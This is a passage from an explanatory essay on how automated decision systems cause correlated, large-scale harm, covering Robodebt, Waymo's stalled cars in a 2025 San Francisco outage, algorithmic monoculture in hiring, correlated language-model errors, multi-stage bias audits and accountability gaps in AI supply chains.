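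The 2026 settlement totals $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. SBS reported that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. They can ask for an individual assessment or take a fixed payment of $1,750 or $1,000, depending mainly on whether the government took money they did not owe. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of payments for individual assessments, almost twelve years after the mass mailings began.

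### When every car waits at once

Robodebt repeated a bad decision, but a sensible decision can also cause harm if thousands of machines make it at the same time, as happened in San Francisco during a power cut on 20 December 2025.

Waymo runs a fleet of driverless taxis in the city. Its cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, but a car may also request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for it before proceeding. This is reasonable for one car, since a short wait is much less harmful than a collision. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

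This outage cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them. For example, if remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and 100 cars send requests at once, the last car waits five minutes and may block a junction during that time.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The backlog became serious at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. Its cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times in the area, and over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

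The city's transport agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026). A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, including one 53-minute call, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledged that it could not fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that its staff had been too busy to record every incident.

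Cars normally request help mostly independently of one another. The power cut caused hundreds of them to request help for the same reason, so their requests became much more correlated just when the remote workers had the least spare capacity. A test with one car at one dark signal would have shown only a short, sensible pause.

### Whether one system is easier to correct

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that a central system is easier to correct than thousands of officials, who each have their own habits and take years to retrain. The system applies one rule that an auditor can inspect, and one change can correct every future decision. Waymo changed its whole fleet after the outage. It can now tell cars that a region has lost power, so that at dark signals they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo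 on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Even Robodebt left records from which the government could work out whom to repay, and those records would not exist if thousands of officials had each misjudged people in their own way.

An audit also works at a scale where appeals fail, because the number of cases it must check does not grow with the number of decisions. Suppose only one averaged debt in five had been wrong. If an auditor had picked 20 debts at random and compared them with payslips, the chance of finding at least one wrong debt would have been 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, whether the department had raised a thousand debts or a million. Rare errors require larger samples. For a 95% chance of finding an error that affects one case in 10,000, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 cases.

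The auditor also needs information from outside the system to check its results against. Glenn examined Robodebt's rules in 2017 and judged its debts accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS", the department that ran it. The problem was the information DHS lacked. In one of Glenn's own case studies, a security guard's debt fell from $3,777.43 to zero once he updated his earnings. Glenn suggested that the department test a sizeable sample of debts, but ministers later cited his report as proof that the scheme was sound.

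Finding an error does not help if the people in charge refuse to act on it. Waymo's failure was visible on the street within hours and stopped the company from carrying passengers, so the company had a strong reason to fix it. The department, by contrast, stood to lose its promised savings if it admitted that averaging was wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended giving outsiders more power over automated government decisions. Agencies would publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, people would have a clear route to a review, and the government would consider a body to audit such systems for fairness as well as technical performance.

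Central correction works best when the harm is reversible. The Australian government could refund money, but it could not undo the deaths that the Federal Court linked to its demands, and a software update could not undo the ambulance's 40-minute delay. A correction can also contain a mistake, which then affects every case unless the operator releases the correction in stages. Fixing one shared cause also leaves the others in place. On 4 July 2026, months after Waymo had changed how its cars handle power cuts, more than 30 of them got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours, KQED reported.

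## What happens when many organisations rely on the same system

Robodebt's averaging rule was used in only one government's benefit system. When many organisations buy the same software from one company, they can all make the same mistake, even if they have nothing else in common. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where planting a single crop lets one disease destroy a whole harvest. Critics worry most about systemic rejection, in which every decision-maker a person applies to turns them down.

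Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they judge independently, someone who applies to all ten has about a one in a thousand chance of being rejected by every one (0.5¹⁰). If they all use the same model with the same cut-off, the chance is one in two, because all ten reach the same decision.

### Two firms and one ranking

Monoculture can also hurt the organisations that share the system. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this can happen in ordinary conditions, and not only in the more familiar scenario where conditions change and a shared algorithm fails everywhere at once. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the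 highest-ranked candidate still available.

In a simplified case, one candidate is a star, worth 1 to the firm that hires her, and everyone else is worth 0. Each firm's own ranking puts the star first 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's, and the vendor's ranking does so 80% of the time. A ranking that doesn't put her first places her too low for either firm to hire her. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

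| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the vendor's |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Firm uses the vendor's | 0.56 | 0.40 |

If both firms use their own rankings, they lose the star only when both miss her, so one of them hires her 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²) and each has a 42% chance of getting her. If both use the vendor's ranking, they miss her together, so one of them hires her only 80% of the time and each has a 40% chance. Yet each firm gains by choosing the vendor's ranking whatever the other does. Its chance rises from 42% to 56% if the other firm uses its own ranking, and from 36% to 40% if the other uses the vendor's. Both therefore choose the vendor's ranking and end up with a 40% chance instead of 42%. They would do best as a pair if only one of them used the vendor, since one of them would then hire the star 92% of the time, but the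 other firm would gain by switching.

With these numbers, both firms choose the vendor and end up worse off only if its ranking finds the star between 75% and 84% of the time. Below 75%, one firm does better by keeping its own ranking. Above 84%, sharing the vendor's ranking works better than using two independent ones.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate shared ranking will trap them in this way. The first condition is that when two independent rankings put different candidates first, the top candidate in either ranking is on average better than the second candidate in the same ranking. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Many standard models of ranking meet both conditions, but in one that does not, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

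The loss may be small. In one of their examples, the firms' hires are worth about 4% less than with independent rankings. In another, with three firms, the value per firm falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) examines how large the loss can get and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". These results concern only the quality of the people hired. To find out what happens to the people rejected, researchers need records of the same applicants at many employers.

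### One vendor, 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. The data run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 3,372,132 applicants, 4,197,168 applications and 1,746 positions.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from those of random people in the pymetrics database. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to include. Resemblance to current staff is a proxy for doing the job well, and as at St George's, it may carry over any prejudice in how the client chose those staff.

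The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 became "recommend" and a score below it became "do not recommend". At the average position, 41.8% of applications received "do not recommend". Bommasani and colleagues treat that label as a rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for people to read. They could not see whom the employers interviewed or hired.

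Forty-two of the models served more than one company, so anyone who applied to two companies with the same model got the same score at both. This was much less common than being scored by different models that used results from the same games. pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant throughout that time.

Some people would be rejected everywhere even if each decision were independent. To estimate how many, the researchers calculate a baseline by multiplying the rejection rates of the positions a person applied to. For three positions that reject 30%, 40% and 50% of their applicants, the baseline is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. That is the chance that three people picked at random, one from each position's applicants, would all be rejected. The researchers then average this figure over everyone who made the same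 number of applications.

Systemic rejection was more common than the baseline predicted, however many positions people applied to. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. That is only about 21 people, so this result is less firm than the one for four applications.

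The researchers could also find out how applicants would have fared elsewhere, because any model can score old game results. pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 models and produced results for 939 people. All of them would have been recommended somewhere, the least successful 52 times.

Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also tried a more realistic version. For each person, they used only models that shared at least one applicant with the models that person had actually faced, which left about 145 models on average. The share of people rejected everywhere first fell below 0.1% at 25 applications, compared with 10 under the baseline. Getting a job would take even more applications, since a recommendation only puts an applicant in front of a recruiter.

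These results show that one vendor's recommendations agree more often than independent decisions would, but the agreement may not be a mistake. If some people suit most jobs better than others do, separate employers who assessed applicants accurately would also agree. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics data with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in the experiment were close to the baseline. For example, 58.2% of fictitious applicants with two applications got no call back from either, against a baseline of 57.7%. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of centralised screening. But the experimenters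 had made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that could lead separate employers to agree. A better comparison would follow real applicants through employers that use different vendors.

### The four-fifths rule, pooled and separate

The same data contain a second problem, which pymetrics's own published analysis had missed. US regulators use the four-fifths rule to decide when a hiring procedure needs scrutiny. An investigator works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who get through, and divides it by the rate of the most successful group. This gives the impact ratio. A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant, which requires a z of at least 1.96:

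z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. An invented example with two positions shows why it matters which applications go into the calculation.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
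| Position 1 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Position 2 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |

For position 1, z is 0.20/0.061, or about 3.3, which shows adverse impact on Black applicants. With the same rates but a tenth as many applicants, z would be 1.0, and the gap could easily be chance. When an auditor pools the two positions, the results no longer show the adverse impact in position 1.

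Across all the pymetrics data, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants. The impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes. But the regulators' guidance applies to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested the positions separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact. This result is corrected for the false alarms that hundreds of tests will produce. Without the correction, the share would be 17.6%.

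Those 82 positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group for each of these positions, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

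pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it. A finding of adverse impact can start an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law, and the researchers could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. The pooled figure is correct, but it is no help to a Black applicant for one of the 82 positions that other positions treat Black applicants better. The mistake could easily recur. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, and its official example of the calculation appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

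### The case in favour of sharing

Raghavan, who helped to develop the two-firm model, has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) first consider the worry that monoculture excludes people from work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. Even with a shared ranking, a candidate rejected by one firm may be hired by the next, because the first firm's choice has left the pool. On this view, anyone who expects monoculture to leave more people unemployed is assuming, without evidence, that it reduces the number of jobs.

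This argument is sound for jobs but does not cover screening. pymetrics recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, so the number of places was not fixed and the number of people rejected could vary. More people ended up with no recommendation than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting past a screen is worth little to someone who then fails to get the job. We cannot settle this from the hiring data, which do not record whom employers hired. The argument also depends on places being limited. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every film award used the same ranking, one actor could win them all.

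Monoculture might still shut out a whole social group. A single algorithm is far more likely to have an extreme bias against a group than 90 algorithms are to all share that bias. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate algorithms can exclude people without ranking them last, since a candidate whom every firm ranks second may never get an offer. They conclude that either arrangement can be worse, depending on what biases the algorithms have. The pymetrics data don't settle which was worse in that case, because they show adverse impact under one vendor but not whether 156 separate systems would have caused less. The data do support one of Hedden and Raghavan's points in favour of monoculture, that it can make discrimination easier to detect. Bommasani and colleagues could test hundreds of positions because a single company held the records and agreed to share them.

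Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a shared system stops people from improving their chances between applications. They dismiss this as a worry about a caricature, because a reasonable algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. The hiring data weaken this reply, because pymetrics was close to the caricature. Applicants carried the same game results from one employer to the next for 330 days at a time, even if they had since taken a course or gained experience. The opposite worry is that a single test encourages people to train for the test instead of the job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can also train for one firm's test when every firm has its own, which the hiring data neither support nor contradict.

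They give more weight to the objection that independent judges bring more information, as in the example of the star. They reply that separate judges often share prejudices anyway, that a firm can profit by finding good people whom a shared ranking overlooks, and that a vendor could combine many algorithms into one. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking that averaged every firm's separate estimates led to the best hires. Separate rankings did almost as well, and an ordinary shared ranking did worst. They concede that the averaged ranking may be impractical, because someone would have to gather every firm's information. The pymetrics models all drew on much the same games, which makes them more like an ordinary shared ranking.

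Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the objection that sharing a system can limit what employers learn. An employer that never hires a certain kind of candidate never finds out whether such people do well. If all employers learn from one shared record, a few bad early results can lead them all to reject a good option permanently, whereas employers with separate records each have their own chance to find out. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, people choosing between two options are more likely to fail to identify the better one if they share a record. In hiring, firms cannot all employ the same person, so they have to try candidates further down the list. Even so, in the simulations, firms that learned separately learned more than firms with an ordinary shared system. The hiring data do not record job performance, so they cannot show whether this happens in practice.

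### Different models, similar mistakes

An employer might try to avoid monoculture by choosing a different vendor from its competitors, but this helps only if the vendors' systems make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

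The researchers then simulated up to 20 firms that used language models to rank real résumés for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. If all the firms had used one model and the same ranking, the figure would have been 75%, so mixing models gave many more applicants at least one interview. Some of the 20% may not have suited the job.

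That last possibility is part of a wider problem with measuring monoculture. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models can agree because some questions are easy and others are hard. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. If every question is equally difficult and the models err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 58% of questions (0.7² + 0.3²). Now suppose half the questions are easy and each model gets 95% of them right, while the other half are hard and each model gets 45% right. Both models still average 70%, but they now match on about 70% of questions, even though neither influences the other.

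When Jo and colleagues allowed for how hard each question was in the data that Kim and colleagues had used, the excess agreement between models shrank sharply in most cases and became slightly negative in some. This does not prove that the models are independent, because researchers estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, and a blind spot that all the models share looks like a hard question. OpenAI's models appeared unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, and correlated only when they added other companies' models. They could not tell whether the smaller set contained a monoculture, but they concluded that the larger set contained some monoculture because its models clustered by origin.

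The same ambiguity affects the hiring data, with an applicant's suitability in place of a question's difficulty. It also affects studies of forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. As with errors within a single system, correlation reduces the benefit of adding more judgements. The effective number of independent forecasts is:

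k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With k = 3 models and a correlation r of 0.77, this gives about 1.2 (Spiro puts it at 1.3), so asking all three is little better than asking one. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a similar result for ten copies of a single model, which had an error correlation of 0.68 and were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that other research found among human forecasters, but the measure probably exaggerates how far the models share mistakes. Two people who each give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcome always differs from both forecasts by the same amount. The three models are also several generations old. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on the website that supplied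 the questions, although the test was too weak to detect a small effect. Those forecasters were far more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts.

A vendor could also reduce systemic rejection by giving each client a different model. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask how well this can work if all the models are trained on one dataset. Training often involves random choices, and where those choices cause the errors, training again can produce an equally accurate model that fails different people. But if the dataset contains nobody from some small group, every model trained on it may reject that group's qualified members. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up one person in a thousand. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%.

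## How knowledge and control are split among those who build and run a system

An employer who buys a hiring model usually cannot see which groups the training data left out. The vendor could add data on them, but may never learn whom the employer turned away. A flaw can last for years because the people who would notice it work for a different organisation from those who could fix it.

### What each role sees and assumes

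Models that detect eye disease from photographs are a simple example. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) describes models that developers trained on clean images to get high performance. In use, small specks of dust on the images made them miss the disease. The table describes a hypothetical product of this kind, with a different organisation in each role.

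| Role | Decides | Can see | Can change | Usually assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collector | Which patients to photograph, with which cameras, and who labels the images | The patients, the cameras and the labelling | The images and labels | The trainer will ask for anything that is missing |
| Trainer | Which images to discard, what to train for, and which test score is good enough | The dataset and the test scores | The model | The labels are right, and clinics will take similar images |
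| Integrator | The score that triggers an alert, and the instructions for use | The model's outputs and documentation, but rarely the training data | The alert threshold and the software around the model | The trainer tested the model on patients like the customers' |
| Operator | Which patients to screen, and what happens after an alert | The patients, the working conditions and some of the outcomes | Staffing, cleaning, and whether to use the product | Someone has tested the product in clinics like this one |

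The trainer knows that the training images were clean but has never visited the clinic. The clinic's staff see dust every day but don't know that the training images had none. Any of the four could prevent the harm. The data collector could photograph patients in ordinary clinics, the trainer could add dusty images, the integrator could make the software ask for a new photograph when it finds specks, and the clinic could clean the lens before each patient. Cleaning the lens is probably the easiest remedy, but the clinic has the least reason to think of it.

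*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that uses a system may not know about a risk its suppliers created. A supplier may know about the risk but keep it confidential, the supplier may not have noticed it, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' products work together. Making suppliers disclose what they know would help only in the first case.

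### Parts that pass and a whole that fails

Suppose an employer screens job applicants in three stages. One company's parser turns each résumé into a standard form and drops people who lack the required qualifications. Another company's ranker scores the rest and sends the better matches to the employer. The employer then interviews everyone above a cut-off score. Two equally qualified groups, A and B, each submit 1,000 applications, and the supplier of each stage checks that stage against the four-fifths rule's minimum ratio of 0.8.

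| | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the parser | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 837 of 1,000 (83.7%) | 0.93 |
| Pass the ranker | 450 of 900 (50%) | 385 of 837 (46%) | 0.92 |
| Pass the cut-off | 225 of 450 (50%) | 177 of 385 (46%) | 0.92 |
| Whole process | 225 of 1,000 (22.5%) | 177 of 1,000 (17.7%) | 0.79 |

Each stage comfortably passes the 0.8 threshold, but the whole process fails because the ratios multiply: 0.93 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.79. The more stages a process has, the higher the ratio each one needs. To reach 0.8 overall, three equal stages would each need a ratio of about 0.928, and five would each need about 0.956. Three stages that only just passed at 0.8 would give an overall ratio of 0.51.

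It is also hard to say which stage is at fault. Raising any one of the three ratios by 0.02 would bring the overall ratio up to 0.80, so the parser's maker, the ranker's maker and the employer can each truthfully say that either of the others could have fixed the problem.

Stages can also interact, so a system can select groups at different rates even when each stage has a ratio of 1.00 in its own test. Suppose the parser drops nobody but fails to read the employment dates on 5% of group A's résumés and 25% of group B's, perhaps because more people in group B use a foreign date format. The ranker's maker tested it on complete forms, where it selected 40% of each group. But the ranker treats missing dates as a lack of experience and rejects the applicant. It therefore selects 38% of group A and 30% of group B, which again gives a ratio of 0.79.

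Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, argue that discrimination by hiring software is hard to trace and correct when the software combines parts from different suppliers. The suppliers may be testing for different things. For example, the maker of the résumé parser might aim to ignore race and sex, while the maker of the candidate ranker aims for equal selection rates. When the combined system discriminates, nobody can easily tell which part caused it, and the organisation that the law holds responsible may be unable to change that part. Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed research and three sets of regulations and did not test a hiring system, so their paper explains how the problem can arise but not how often it does.

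They also claim that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if all of them cooperated, which seems too strong. An employer who knows each applicant's group doesn't need to understand the software to count how many from each group apply and how many get through. Counts between the stages would reveal the pattern in the table. The missing dates would take longer to find, because someone would have to compare the parser's forms with the original résumés.

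An employer may not have the data it needs to audit its hiring system. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed control some of the necessary applicant data and have no obligation to share it. Vendors may not keep old versions of their models, and employers may not record the settings they used, so the system that produced a rejection may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates it.

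### Data problems that surface late

Sambasivan and colleagues at Google use the term "data cascade" for a data problem that sets off a series of worsening effects at later stages. Between May and July 2020 they interviewed 53 people developing AI for uses such as cancer detection, landslide detection and suicide prevention. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States, and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and Ghana. Each interview lasted about 75 minutes and covered where the data came from, how the developers judged its quality and what happened later.

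Data cascades had affected 92% of the interviewees, and 45.3% reported two or more in a single project. The consequences included expensive rework, abandoned projects and harm to the communities the systems were meant to help. The cascades were hard to see as they developed, and the teams had few measures that would have warned them.

Developers sometimes judge a dataset by how well a model trained on it performs. That check would have been misleading for the eye-disease models, because removing dusty images from both the training and test data can raise a model's score while making it less useful to a dusty clinic.

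The interviewees knew that data quality mattered, and many felt a strong moral commitment to the people they were trying to help, so telling developers to care more would probably achieve little. Sambasivan and colleagues put more weight on incentives, since the field rewards people for building new models and treats data work as a chore. They also concluded that teams could have avoided most of the cascades by taking deliberate care with the data.

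The 92% figure is a share of interviewees, not of projects. The researchers found many of them through professional networks and personal contacts, asked specifically about the later effects of data problems, and chose fields in which good data are scarce. The study is good evidence that data cascades happen in many countries and kinds of work, but not of how common they are in AI as a whole.

### Harm as someone else's job

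Developers may also know about a possible harm and leave it to someone else. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but nearly always thought someone outside their team should prevent it.

Their reasons depended on where they worked in the chain. One person who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment and can't stop a customer from using it to make gun barrels. An engineer had assembled a machine-translation demonstration from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the framework, because other people had built it, and he expected the next engineer to know that translations can be biased. At a company that made virtual-reality products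 for defence clients, a technical lead was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Widder and Nafus trace these attitudes partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. A programmer can use a part through its interface, the agreed set of inputs and outputs, without knowing how it works inside. They argue that engineers who learn to ignore the inside of other people's code can come to ignore the people their own code affects. Ruster's research review, *Responsible AI Practices*, also lists modularity as one of four common barriers to responsible work.

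Dividing the work can also keep knowledge from the people who need it. A student building cancer-detection software did not know what the X-ray machine looked like or how it gathered its data, so he could not judge the limits of his dataset. At one company, engineers often filled in the ethics assessments. A researcher there who regularly talked to customers thought he might do this better, but it was not his role.

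Sometimes one person happened to see enough to act. An engineer watched the videos a client had supplied as training data for an "object tracking" project, and saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night. She may have been the only person on her team who looked at the videos. She realised that the system would report workers on a break as doing nothing, and her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew.

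Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people, which is too few to show how widespread these attitudes are, and they did not measure whether the attitudes led to harm. The interviewees had a point, since someone who writes a general method for training models can't list everything it will be used for. Their assumption that the next person will check is harder to defend, because it can mean relying, as the translation engineer did, on the expertise of people they might never meet.

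### The accountability horizon

Even a developer who accepts responsibility might not know enough about the supply chain to act on it. An organisation generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with, but may know nothing about the rest. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call this limit the organisation's "accountability horizon".

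This split in knowledge makes it hard to assess risks, because an assessor has to know both how developers made the system and how people will use it. A company that sells access to a model can't foresee everything its customers will do with it. Customers know what they want the model for, but usually can't inspect it or find out how the company tested it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both to assess the risks reliably.

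The chain of suppliers can also change from one use to the next. For example, a camera product might send an image to one company's service to check for a face. If the service finds one, the product might send the image to a second company's service to identify the person, and then to a third company's system to raise an alarm. If there is no face, only the first company is involved. A list of suppliers made in advance would not show which ones contributed to a particular result.

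The paper by Cobbe and colleagues is a conceptual argument without measurements. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) expresses part of that argument as a directed graph. Each node is a dataset or a model, and an arrow runs from each node to whatever developers made from it. If a developer can see only m arrows back, any link between nodes further away is a "hidden interaction".

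Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model further on a specialised medical dataset. If the company can see only one step back in its supply chain, it can see the model and the dataset but not where either came from. If both came partly from the same collection of old patient records, the new model may be overconfident about cases that resemble those records. The company would have no reason to look for this, because its two suppliers appear unrelated.

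Outsiders can now see some of the links between companies. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues mapped the industry using more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles and press releases. They started from 36 developers of large models and used a language model to extract the relationships that each document described. After they removed rarely mentioned organisations, the map contained 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. One chain runs from OpenAI through Microsoft's cloud service to ByteDance, which uses OpenAI's models under a Microsoft licence. The map also shows that Scale AI had prepared training data for four competitors, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

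When the researchers checked 50 randomly chosen relationships against their sources, 45 were correct in every detail they checked, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the other four. This suggests the recorded links are accurate, but the check doesn't measure how many are missing. Private deals do not appear in public documents, and the map is most complete around the largest developers. It also records which organisations are linked, but not which model is inside which product. An employer could use it to learn about a large supplier's business partners, but probably not to find out where its own résumé parser came from.

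### What the next organisation cannot see or undo

Information can also lose accuracy as it passes along the chain. Suppose an employer has to explain why its software rejected an applicant, but the software relies on other companies' models. The employer can explain its own model and combine the result with the explanations its suppliers provide. Hopkins and colleagues prove that the error in the combined explanation can grow quickly with the length of the chain. In simplified notation, their result is:

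error ≤ Cᵈ⁻¹e + K(1 + C + … + Cᵈ⁻²)

- d is the number of models in the chain.
- e is the error in the explanation of the first model.
- C is the factor by which each later model can multiply the error it inherits.
- K is the new error that each later model can add.

If C is 2 and both e and K are 1, the error can reach 3 with two models, 7 with three and 31 with five. The error can grow exponentially only if C is greater than 1. In simulations with small neural networks, the combined explanations pointed further from the right direction as the chain got longer, and applicants who followed them would have had to change more about themselves to be accepted. An employer could avoid this error by testing the whole chain directly, but that can take hundreds or thousands of queries to the suppliers' models for each explanation.

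Early decisions can also limit what later developers can achieve. Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to tell land birds from water birds in photographs, with the background (land or water) standing in for a sensitive trait such as race. They trained base models under fairness constraints of different kinds and strengths, then adapted each one to new data, sometimes with a different fairness goal. The adapted models did not simply inherit the original constraint, and could even reverse it. But the stronger the original constraint, the more accuracy the adapted models had to give up for a given level of fairness. The base model's constraint affected this trade-off more than the later developer's goal did.

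Leaving out fairness constraints is a design choice too, so the experiment is not an argument against using them. The experiment also probably understates how much later developers can change a model, because the researchers retrained only the last layer of each one. A developer who could retrain the whole model could change more, although companies that sell access to a model often do not allow that.

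Chatbots have a further hidden layer, the system prompt, which is a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that takes priority over it. The company that developed the model may write one set of instructions, and companies that build products on the model can add their own without seeing the others. Suppose the company that builds a pharmacy's chatbot tells it to give the dose first and the safety warnings last, and the pharmacy later adds an instruction to keep every answer under 40 words. Both instructions are sensible, but together they may cut off the warnings, and the patient would see only a short, clear answer.

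In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested how much system prompts can change a model's answers. They told six commercial models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and asked for descriptions of all 50 groups. They then measured how much the negativity of each group's description varied with the user's stated group. For five models, it varied more when the system prompt named the user's group than when the user's message did. For GPT-4o mini, it varied about equally in both cases. For example, when the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who often lack courage and conviction. When the user's message gave the same information, its description was neutral.

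The researchers attribute the difference to where the information appeared, but the wording differed too. The system prompt told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message said only "I am" followed by the group. The extra instruction may explain much of the effect. The experiment also did not test conflicting instructions from several companies. It does show that a sentence or two hidden from users can change how a model describes other people, and that testing the model without those sentences would miss the change.

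### The case for dividing the work

Few hospitals or employers could build these systems alone, because advanced models require scarce expertise and large amounts of data and computing power. A company that specialises in one part can spread the cost over many customers. Hopkins and colleagues see the growth of AI supply chains as a sign of a healthy industry. Reuse can also improve safety, because many customers can report faults in a shared component and one fix can reach them all.

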